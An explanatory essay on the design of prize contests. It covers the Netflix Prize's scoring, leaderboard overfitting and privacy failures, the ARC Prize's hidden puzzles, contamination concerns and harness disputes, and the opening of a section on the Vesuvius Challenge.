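Unlike proofs, predictions can be right to different degrees, so a contest for them needs a score. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, used an algorithm called Cinematch to predict how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. It offered $1 million to anyone who could make those predictions 10% more accurate. Netflix already had the ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which to score entries, at no extra cost because its customers had rated huge numbers of films. To test entries, it only had to withhold some of those ratings from contestants.

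Under its contest rules, Netflix (2006) let entrants download a training set of 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films and television series. Entrants also received a list of 2,817,131 other customer-film pairs, with the date of each rating but not the rating itself. An entry was a list of predicted ratings for all of those pairs. The withheld ratings formed a hidden test set, meaning known answers that the organiser keeps from entrants and uses to score their entries.

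Netflix split the withheld ratings at random into two nearly equal halves, a quiz set and a test set, and told nobody which ratings were in which. It published each team's quiz score on a public leaderboard, but kept the test scores secret and used only those to decide who won the prize.

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, explain that Netflix withheld some of the most recent ratings because it cared more about predicting future ratings than explaining old ones. Netflix also identified 1,408,395 released ratings that resembled the withheld ones, so that teams could test their models themselves before submitting entries.

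Teams could submit once a week at first, and soon once a day. When a team's quiz score passed the target, a 30-day last-call period began, during which any team could submit more entries. The entry with the best test score at the end won, with ties going to the earlier submission. The winners then had a week to hand over their source code and a description of their method. They also had to license the method to Netflix and let it publish the description. The judges checked only that the code could reasonably have produced the predictions. Because a computer did the scoring, Netflix could handle 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams.

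### Root mean squared error

Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, or RMSE. To calculate it, you take the difference between each prediction and the actual rating, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root of the average. The table shows the first part of this calculation for five invented ratings.

| Film | Actual rating | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
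|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 5.5. Their average is 1.1, and the RMSE is the square root of that, about 1.05. A perfect set of predictions would score 0. Film D alone accounts for 4 of the 5.5, because squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. If the prediction for film D had been 2 stars instead of 3, the RMSE would have been about 0.71.

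Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test half. To win, a team needed an RMSE at least 10% lower, or 0.9 × 0.9525 = 0.85725, which Netflix wrote as 0.8572. The quiz half was slightly easier to predict. Cinematch scored 0.9514 there, so the equivalent target on the public leaderboard was 0.8563.

The prize therefore asked for a reduction of less than a tenth of a star in this measure of error. Even this small reduction was hard to achieve. Predicting each film's average rating for every customer would have scored about 1.05, so Cinematch was nearly 10% better than the most obvious method, and Netflix wanted about the same improvement again.

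### How a leaderboard gives away the answers

Every published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. With enough scores, an entrant can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to do this with random guesses. They imagined a contest that has 12,000 hidden yes-or-no answers and publishes scores on 4,000 of them. The attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps only those that, by luck, get slightly more than half of those 4,000 right. For each question, the final entry uses the most common answer in the lists kept.

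This works because each surviving list is right slightly more often than wrong on the public questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The vote should get about 57% of the public answers right with 400 random lists and about 64% with 1,600. The attacker doesn't need to know which questions are public. But the vote gets only about half of the other 8,000 right, because the published scores contained no information about them. In a contest run like Netflix's, the attacker would rise on the leaderboard and then lose. The limit of one submission a day also helps, since submitting 1,600 lists would take more than four years.

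The secret half protects the prize money but leaves the public leaderboard misleading. To fix this, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, an algorithm that publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Most random lists then reveal almost nothing, and each lucky one raises the score that the next must beat. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than with the square root of that number. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts data competitions, the Ladder barely changed the top ten.

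Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) pointed out that an attacker who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best to beat. It also calculated that the theory guarantees a leaderboard accurate to 0.01 only with about a million hidden examples, far more than most contests have. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) described a modified attack that beats the standard Ladder, but found that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly stops it.

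All these attacks are deliberate, but an honest team can also fit the public answers by accident if it keeps whichever changes happen to raise its score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that Kaggle contests often showed significant amounts of this problem, called overfitting. Five years later, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared entrants' public and secret scores in 120 Kaggle contests. They found little overfitting, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions. Most of the large gaps between scores came from contests with very small test sets, one of which had only 90 public examples, or from contests where the test data was not split randomly into public and secret parts. They suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

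Blum and Hardt had already suggested why honest entrants might overfit little. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its new model is clearly better than its last one behaves much as if the Ladder were in place. But Roelofs and colleagues studied only contests in which entrants sorted things into categories, and left open whether overfitting is worse when entrants predict a number, as they did for Netflix.

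Newer research also suggests that the problem is real but usually modest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined software that tries many combinations of a model's settings and keeps the one with the best score. This did no harm to performance on fresh data in about 60% of runs, and some harm in the rest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that researchers commonly tune their models on test data. When other researchers built new versions of two popular image-recognition tests, models scored up to 15 percentage points lower, but the 2026 paper attributes most of the drop to differences in the new images.

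A prize organiser should still keep the scores on half the test data secret, because someone competing for $1 million has more reason to exploit a leaderboard than a researcher who wants a good result. Withholding those scores takes almost no extra work if the organiser already has the answers. Secrecy doesn't help if an entrant has seen the answers elsewhere, which is a growing problem with AI models trained on much of the internet.

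### Fast gains, then slow ones

The contest opened on 2 October 2006, and a team beat Cinematch within a week. By the end of the first year the leading team was 8.43% better than Cinematch on the quiz half. The second year added only about one percentage point, and the last two-thirds of a point took until the summer of 2009.

Much of the early progress came from matrix factorisation, a method that the programmer Brandyn Webb described on a personal website as Simon Funk. It gives each film and each customer a list of numbers. One number might reflect how far a film is aimed at teenagers, and the customer's matching number would reflect how much that person likes such films. The program multiplies each pair of numbers and adds up the results to predict a rating. Nobody chooses the traits in advance, because the program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit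 the known ratings as well as possible. Funk's early score of 0.8914 was a 6.3% improvement.

The later gains came mostly from blending many models. Models that make different mistakes can cancel out some of each other's errors, so a poor model may still improve a good blend. Joseph Sill, an entrant, describes a model based only on the day of the week in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010). Customers tended to give lower ratings on Mondays and higher ones at weekends. The model was terrible by itself, but it could improve a blend whose other models ignored the day.

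Teams merged for the same reason. Sill joined the Grand Prize Team, which was open to anyone who could improve its score. Its founders would keep a third of any winnings and divide the rest among the newcomers according to how much each had improved the score. An improvement of 0.0001 was worth almost $7,000.

On 26 June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three leading teams, passed the target on the quiz half and started the 30-day last call. Its main rivals then combined into a team of about 30 people called The Ensemble, which stayed off the leaderboard until the day before the deadline. When the contest closed on 26 July, The Ensemble led the leaderboard by 0.8553 to 0.8554.

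BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble both scored 0.8567 on the secret test half of the hidden data. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier. The Ensemble would have won if Netflix had paid the leader on the public leaderboard.

### How much the scores could show

The winners had used the leaderboard for more than checking their progress. To choose the best weights for a blend, a team needs to know how closely each model's predictions follow the true ratings, which Netflix had hidden. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain how their team worked this out from the published scores. If *x* is a prediction and *y* is the true rating, then

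*xy* = ½ [*y*² + *x*² − (*y* − *x*)²].

The team knew its own predictions, *x*, so it could calculate the average of *x*². It had a figure for how widely the quiz ratings, *y*, varied, which gave it the average of *y*². The average of (*y* − *x*)² is the square of the published RMSE. From these three averages it could calculate the average of *xy* for each model, the last quantity it needed to fit the weights by linear regression. In effect, the team fitted its blend to more than 1.4 million hidden ratings.

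This was bound to cause some overfitting, and Töscher and colleagues estimated how much. With 800 models, they expected the quiz score to look about 0.0007 better than it should. They reduced this by roughly 0.0003 with ridge regression, a technique that pulls the weights towards zero. They also expected a random difference of about 0.0007 between the two halves, so they couldn't be sure they had really passed the target. They beat it by 0.0009 on the quiz half and by 0.0005 on the test half. The 0.0004 difference was close to the overfitting they had predicted, though with that much random variation the match may be luck.

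The gap between the top two teams was far smaller. Feuerverger and colleagues report that the winners scored 0.856704 on the test half and The Ensemble scored 0.856714, so the winners would have finished first even without the rule on ties, but by only 0.00001.

The two teams' predictions were later combined, which makes it possible to estimate how much such a gap means. A simple average of the two scored 0.8555, better than either team alone. Averaging two sets of predictions lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the average squared difference between them, which implies that the teams' predictions typically differed by about 0.09 of a star. For two equally good entries that differed by this much, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.00008 between their scores on a test set of this size. That is eight times the actual gap, so the scores were no real evidence that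 one team's method was better.

Close finishes are common in these contests. When Blum and Hardt tested the ten leading entries in their Kaggle contest, only two differed significantly from the top one. An organiser still has to award the prize, and a published tie-break is a fair way to decide who gets it. But a funder who wants the best method should look at several of the leading entries, since their order may be mostly luck.

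Netflix was also lucky with its target. People don't rate films consistently, so no algorithm can predict their ratings perfectly. Feuerverger and colleagues thought a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could do with this data, and they credited Netflix's staff with "fortuitous insight". If Netflix had asked for 12%, the contest might have run for years without a winner, and nobody could have known beforehand that the target was out of reach.

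### Whether Netflix wanted a lower RMSE

Netflix wanted customers to find films they would enjoy, so they would keep paying for the service. RMSE was an imperfect proxy for this goal. For example, a customer sees only a few recommendations, so it makes little difference whether Cinematch predicts 1.5 or 2.2 stars for a film it will never suggest. RMSE counts that error as much as one of the same size on a film at the top of the list.

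An algorithm with a lower RMSE can even make worse recommendations. Suppose a customer would give one film 5 stars and another 4. An algorithm that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an RMSE of about 0.55 but recommends the wrong film first. One that predicts 4 and 3 has an RMSE of 1 but ranks the films correctly. Feuerverger and colleagues mention other measures that Netflix could have used, including one based on how well an algorithm ranks films. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, defended RMSE during the contest, arguing that even a 1% improvement noticeably changed which films were in a customer's top ten.

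The contest data also included information that a working recommender would not have. Netflix gave entrants the date of every withheld rating, and two members of the winning team used the dates to count how many films a customer had rated that day. As Sill explains, someone who rated dozens of films in one day had probably seen most of them long ago, and some films get higher ratings from memory than straight after viewing. Using these counts made the predictions noticeably more accurate and accounted for at least part of the winning improvement. But Netflix has to recommend a film before the customer watches it, when nobody knows on what day the customer will rate it or how many other films they will rate that day.

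Netflix never put the full winning blend into service, as two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained on the company's technology blog in 2012. Its live system did use two methods from the best entry of the first year, matrix factorisation and a neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Together they had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% lower than Cinematch's. Engineers first had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take account of new ratings as they came in. Netflix also tested some of the later methods, but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then its business was moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could observe what people watched and relied less on their star ratings.

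Sill, writing two years earlier, gives a more favourable account. He reports that Netflix had adopted many, though not all, of the winning techniques, and that customer loyalty had increased as a result. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, called the contest "a big winner" for the company. Both accounts can be true, because Netflix could use ideas from the contest without running all 800 models. But Netflix got most of the practical benefit in the first year, and the $1 million prize was for a final improvement that the company mostly didn't need.

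The rules made this outcome likely. They set no limit on the number of models, the computing time or the cost of running the system, just as the Ansari rules included no measure of the price of a seat. Entrants therefore had an incentive to add another model even if it lowered the RMSE by only 0.0001. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 sets of predictions would have been enough to pass the target on the quiz half, although 11 of those were themselves blends of other models. Netflix could have limited how long an entry took to run on a standard computer. Judging would have been harder, because every leading entry would have had to be run, but the winner would have been closer to something the company could use.

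### What researchers gained

The prize looks better as a way to advance research. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who taught machine learning at Caltech, wrote in a note published with Sill's article that Netflix had provided several orders of magnitude more data than researchers studying recommendation algorithms usually had. Töscher and colleagues thought the contest had boosted the field because it allowed direct comparisons between methods and encouraged open discussion. The contest also made matrix factorisation a leading technique. Feuerverger and colleagues found that the literature resulting from the contest had become too large to list in full.

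The techniques spread quickly. Abu-Mostafa set the Netflix problem as a class project once during the contest and once after it ended. One team in the second class was making as much progress in a week as the original competitors had made in months. The students could do this because the leading teams had published their methods, in part to meet the requirements of Netflix's smaller annual prizes.

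It is hard to say how much of this was due to the prize and how much to the data. Netflix could have released the ratings without offering money, and researchers would surely have used them. But the leaderboard gave everyone the same test, and the money and publicity drew people from outside the field. Two members of the winning team had no formal training in machine learning and worked on the problem alongside full-time jobs.

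### What the customers lost

Before it released the ratings, Netflix tried to protect its customers' privacy by replacing their names with random numbers, deleting some ratings, and changing other ratings and some of the dates. The changes were small enough that Cinematch scored about the same on the altered data as on the original.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that this wasn't enough. Few people have rated the same combination of films at about the same times, so a handful of ratings can identify a customer. They calculated that someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings, even if two were wrong, and the dates to within two weeks could find that customer's record in 99% of cases. They then compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two people who were almost certainly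 in both. Anyone who made such a match could see all the films the person had rated privately on Netflix, which might reveal their politics or sexuality. Feuerverger and colleagues say that identification "might theoretically be possible", which understates the result.

In December 2009 four customers sued Netflix, alleging that the data release had broken a US law that protects video rental records. Netflix had already announced a second contest, with another $1 million in prizes, that would have given entrants customers' ages, genders and postcodes as well as their past film choices. It cancelled the contest in March 2010, after the lawsuit was filed and the Federal Trade Commission raised privacy concerns, and settled the case the same month.

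Better anonymisation would not easily have solved the problem, because the individual pattern of tastes that made each customer's ratings useful to researchers also made the customer identifiable. An organiser can instead keep sensitive data on its own computers and ask entrants to submit programs that run there. This protects the people in the data much better, but outsiders cannot explore the data freely, as they could with the Netflix ratings.

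## Keeping a test fair while AI improves: the ARC Prize

Entrants in the ARC Prize submit programs and never see the test puzzles. An AI developer who got hold of the puzzles could train a model on the answers, and the model's score would then be a poor measure of its ability to solve new problems. Keeping the test hard enough has been more difficult than keeping it secret. AI has improved so fast that the organisers have had to replace the test twice, and a commercial model came close to a perfect score on the newest version within six months.

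François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, and their ARC Prize Foundation has held a contest on Kaggle every year since.

### A puzzle and its score

An ARC-AGI puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program receives the colours as numbers. In the invented puzzle below, 0 is an empty cell and each slash starts a new row.

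| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 6 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 8 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 8 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 8 0 / 1 8 0 |
| Test | 2 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 3 0 0 | ? |

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column and pile up, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 3 0 5. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and every puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), solvers need only the kind of knowledge that children typically have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count.

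The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, so someone who can't tell whether the 2 should land on top of the 3 or replace it can submit both versions. At least one attempt must match the correct answer in every cell, and an answer with 899 of 900 cells right scores nothing. This makes checking automatic and gives random guessing almost no chance of success, since even a three-by-three grid in ten colours has a billion possible answers.

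### What each rule prevents

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. People use the public puzzles to learn the format and train their systems. The Foundation uses 120 semi-private puzzles for the leaderboard during the contest and for testing commercial models. Scores on another 120 puzzles, which are private, determine the winner. These last two sets work much like the quiz and test halves of Netflix's hidden ratings.

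The Foundation has a semi-private set because it can't test a commercial model without sending the puzzles to the developer's servers, where they might leak into training data. In June 2026 it refused to test one model because the terms of use required the test data to be retained. The private puzzles never go to such servers, because the contest rules bar entries from using the internet. Without that rule, a program could send the puzzles to its author or have a commercial model solve them.

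The second rule limits spending on computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. This stops a rich team from buying a win by trying vast numbers of candidate solutions. The winner of the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, used this kind of brute-force search to solve about 20% of the puzzles.

Winners must also publish their code. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but could not win because it did not publish its code. The rule has helped later entrants, since the 2025 winner built on the system that won in 2024. It also keeps out the companies with the strongest models, because they don't want to give those models away for a prize of this size.

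### From 20% to 91%

The Foundation offered more than $1 million in 2024, including a grand prize for solving 85% of the private puzzles. The ARChitects team won the top-score award with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their system used test-time training, in which a program trains a little more on each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 and the winning score dropped to 24%. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won with a fairly small language model that it trained on many artificial puzzles before using test-time training. No team won the grand prize in either year.

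Then four teams passed 85% in one year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which the Foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. A separate contest on the new ARC-AGI-3 offered $700,000 for a score of 100%. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, so under the rules the $700,000 carries over to the next contest.

In March, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised a $200,000 bonus to the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Faisal reports that the four teams instead shared $150,000, and does not explain the difference. Sharing was arguably fairer, because teams saw only their semi-private scores during the contest and could not know who had passed first. But if the Foundation changed the terms after people had started work, it risked losing their trust. The Foundation had also guaranteed a main award of $425,000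 to the best eligible team, whatever its score, because this was the last year for ARC-AGI-2.

A fixed threshold is also imprecise when the test has only 120 puzzles. A system that can solve 82% of all puzzles of this kind would, by luck alone, get at least 85% of a random 120 right roughly one time in five. Netflix had more than a million hidden ratings, but ARC-AGI puzzles are harder to produce because people have to invent each one and test it on volunteers. Chen's margin of six points is fairly comfortable, but an organiser with so few test items should still expect luck to decide some narrow wins and losses.

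### How a test can fall while the prize stands

Commercial models passed the contest's entrants long before anyone won. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its most expensive setting. This exceeded the 85% target only weeks after the 2024 contest had ended without a grand prize winner. But o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, its code was secret and it cost far more than the contest allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation promised to continue the contest until an efficient, open-source system reached 85%.

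The same thing happened with the next two versions of the test.

| Date of result | System | Test | Score | Cost | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Within contest limit | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | Far above limit | No |
| Late 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle | Yes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle | No |
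| Late 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 a puzzle | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | About $19,000 in all | No |
| December 2026 | Chen | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Within contest limit | Yes |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Within contest limit | Yes |

The eligible scores come from the private sets and the others from the semi-private ones, so small differences between the two groups mean little. At the end of 2025, the start-up Poetiq's system solved a little over twice the share of puzzles that NVARC's did, at about 155 times the cost.

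The prize was therefore for solving the puzzles with a cheap method that anyone could inspect and run. A news report that "AI has beaten ARC-AGI" can be true while the grand prize remains unclaimed. Paying for such a method was reasonable, since the companies already had reason to chase the highest score at any price but no reason to publish how they did it. However, an unclaimed prize is poor evidence about what AI can do. GPT-6 Astra had almost finished ARC-AGI-3 three months before the 2026 contest ended with the $700,000 unclaimed.

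More computing had previously helped less. ARC Prize (2024) reported that scores on a secondary leaderboard, where people could use commercial models and a thousand times the computing, had stayed close to those in the main contest all year. The scores diverged with o3, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

Two years later, entrants working offline on a small budget had passed 85% on a harder test. The published code from earlier contests must have helped, and so must the general improvement in AI models that anyone can download, which would have happened without the prize. The results don't show how much each contributed.

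### Learning the test without seeing the answers

Hiding the private puzzles stops a model from memorising their answers, but a developer can still train it on millions of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's report on the third version of its test, describes how. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, few of the private puzzles will require an idea that the model has not practised.

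The Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main published evidence comes from a 2025 test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material.

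That is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence of an unfair score. The public puzzles had been on the internet since 2019, so a model could have picked up the colours from them or from the many papers and programs about them. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledged that it could not tell whether the exposure was intentional and did not know how much it had helped.

Overfitting is also hard to distinguish from legitimate preparation. NVARC won the 2025 contest partly by training on artificial puzzles. The rules allowed this, although it is close to what the Foundation suspects the AI companies of doing. Such training is good engineering for a contest about solving ARC-AGI puzzles, but it becomes a problem when people treat the score as a measure of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

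The Foundation concluded that a private test set should differ in kind from the public examples. The usual practice, which Netflix followed, is instead to split similar data at random so that scores on one part predict scores on the other. With a random split, entrants know what to prepare for, which is fine if the funder wants a tool for a known job but doesn't work well if the funder wants to know how a system copes with surprises.

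### A test made of games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has a handful of keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the aim, and has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then win over several levels of increasing difficulty.

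ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The public games are easier and leave out many of the ideas that appear in the others.

The Foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If the AI took 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last five-fifteenths, so an AI that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the human and then gets stuck scores 40%.

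The score counts only moves, so it penalises blind trial and error. That approach had worked too well in a preview contest in 2025, where the best two entries both searched through as many actions as they could. A model can still think for as long as it likes before each move, and the Foundation reports the cost separately.

An AI can therefore finish many levels and still get a low score. If it finished every level of every game with twice the human number of actions, it would score only 25%. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

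Building all this took far more work than checking the results. The Foundation set up a small game studio, tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, and kept fewer than a third of the games. It paid each tester at least $115 a session, so their fees alone must have exceeded $55,000. It also used software to play each game at random, to make sure that random play would rarely beat a level. Each entry is very easy to check, but the organiser has to do and fund most of the work of a fair test before anyone enters, and again for each new version.

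ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on its semi-private games. By July the record was around 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

### The same model with different software

GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% on the same games that month. The difference came from the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test.

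At launch the Foundation decided to give models as little help as possible. It did not want to reward the human ingenuity that goes into a harness, and it had evidence that such help could be misleading. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The Foundation inferred that success with a special harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. That seems too strong, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked from, and the harness still carried over very well to one of them.

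In July 2026 OpenAI made the opposite objection, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup had severely hampered its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup deleted the oldest parts too. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

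By then some people had already drawn conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous for a model so good at other things. The score was low at least partly because the model could not remember its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had the better argument. Every test of an AI model uses a harness, and deleting the model's reasoning after each move is as much a design choice as keeping it. The human testers remembered their earlier reasoning, and the two settings contained no hints about the games. Chollet largely agreed. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that harnesses built for the test were off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if developers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

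The Foundation now uses two setups. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses each company's own system for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
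| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | Not reported |

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% under either. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points in one column and 2.5 in the other.

The adapter raises scores without raising costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results at several levels of reasoning effort. At the "high" level, it scored 54.8% for about $41,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter. A model that remembers its plans makes fewer moves and repeats less of its reasoning.

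Harnesses built specially for the games can score higher, but their results need more caution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% without the harness. But when a game scored below 80%, the team reran it with more reasoning and kept the better score. People can also study the public games in detail before building a harness. The Foundation showed how little a public score can mean when it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

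These arguments matter less for the prize than for the leaderboard of commercial models. A contest entry is a complete system, and its author can build any harness that fits the rules. A clever harness is part of the solution if the funder wants a system that plays the games well, but it is a problem if the funder wants to learn about the model inside. The funder has to decide which it wants before writing the win condition, because one score can't measure both.

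ARC Prize has accepted donations from AI labs whose models it tests, so it also has to make these decisions about its own donors. It says that they have no influence on testing or scores. Publishing the testing software and the results from both harnesses makes this claim easier for outsiders to check.

### Whether a win shows general intelligence

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It has never claimed that a high score on one of its tests would prove that a system has this ability. Chollet proposed a different sign in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

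By this standard, when AI beats a test, one gap between people and machines has closed, and the organisers look for another. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the ability to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

The complaint that replacing the tests moves the goalposts is partly unfair, since the Foundation said from the start that it would keep replacing them, and any single test can become a target for training. But the organisers have also been too confident about what AI could not do. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues placed machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" firmly in the realm of science fiction. Later that year, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is debatable whether the proof shifted a paradigm, but it came much closer than "science fiction" suggests.

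Other critics doubt that the scores measure intelligence even in the narrower sense. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) attributes the fall of the earlier tests to optimisation in its headline. It reports that Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by adjusting the prompt and the code around an OpenAI model. The Foundation partly agreed, saying at the end of 2025 that closing the remaining gap to 85% was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so cheaply would take new science.

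In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a few thousandths of a cent each. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest scored slightly lower, though on the private puzzles. Case and Danger take their result as a sign that symbolic programs can show some fluid intelligence. A sceptic could equally conclude that modest scores are weak evidence of intelligence in any system, because a simple search can solve a fair share of the puzzles. Neither interpretation accounts for a score above 90% on the private puzzles, which search alone has not come close to reaching.

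ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence, because a player has to discover the goal as well as the rule. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In short games like these, which require no language or outside knowledge, it learns at least as efficiently as people do. The games don't test most of what people learn, including anything that takes months or depends on other people. They also don't test economically valuable work, which is the basis of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and EconoTimes (2026) noted that the result left open whether the model met that definition.

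The Foundation pays for a score on one version of the test at a time. If Chollet's sign of AGI were the win condition, the prize could never be awarded, because nobody can show that a harder test is impossible to devise, only that nobody has devised one yet.

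## Checking a discovery without an answer key: the Vesuvius Challenge

The organisers of the Vesuvius Challenge had no known answers to compare entries with, unlike the organisers of the ARC Prize, who write their own puzzles. They wanted text from rolled-up scrolls that nobody had read for almost 2,000 years, and an image of convincing but false Greek handwriting might look much like an image of the real thing. They also couldn't count on finding a copy of a known book, because every text that scholars have so far identified from the scrolls' library survives nowhere else, according to Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*.

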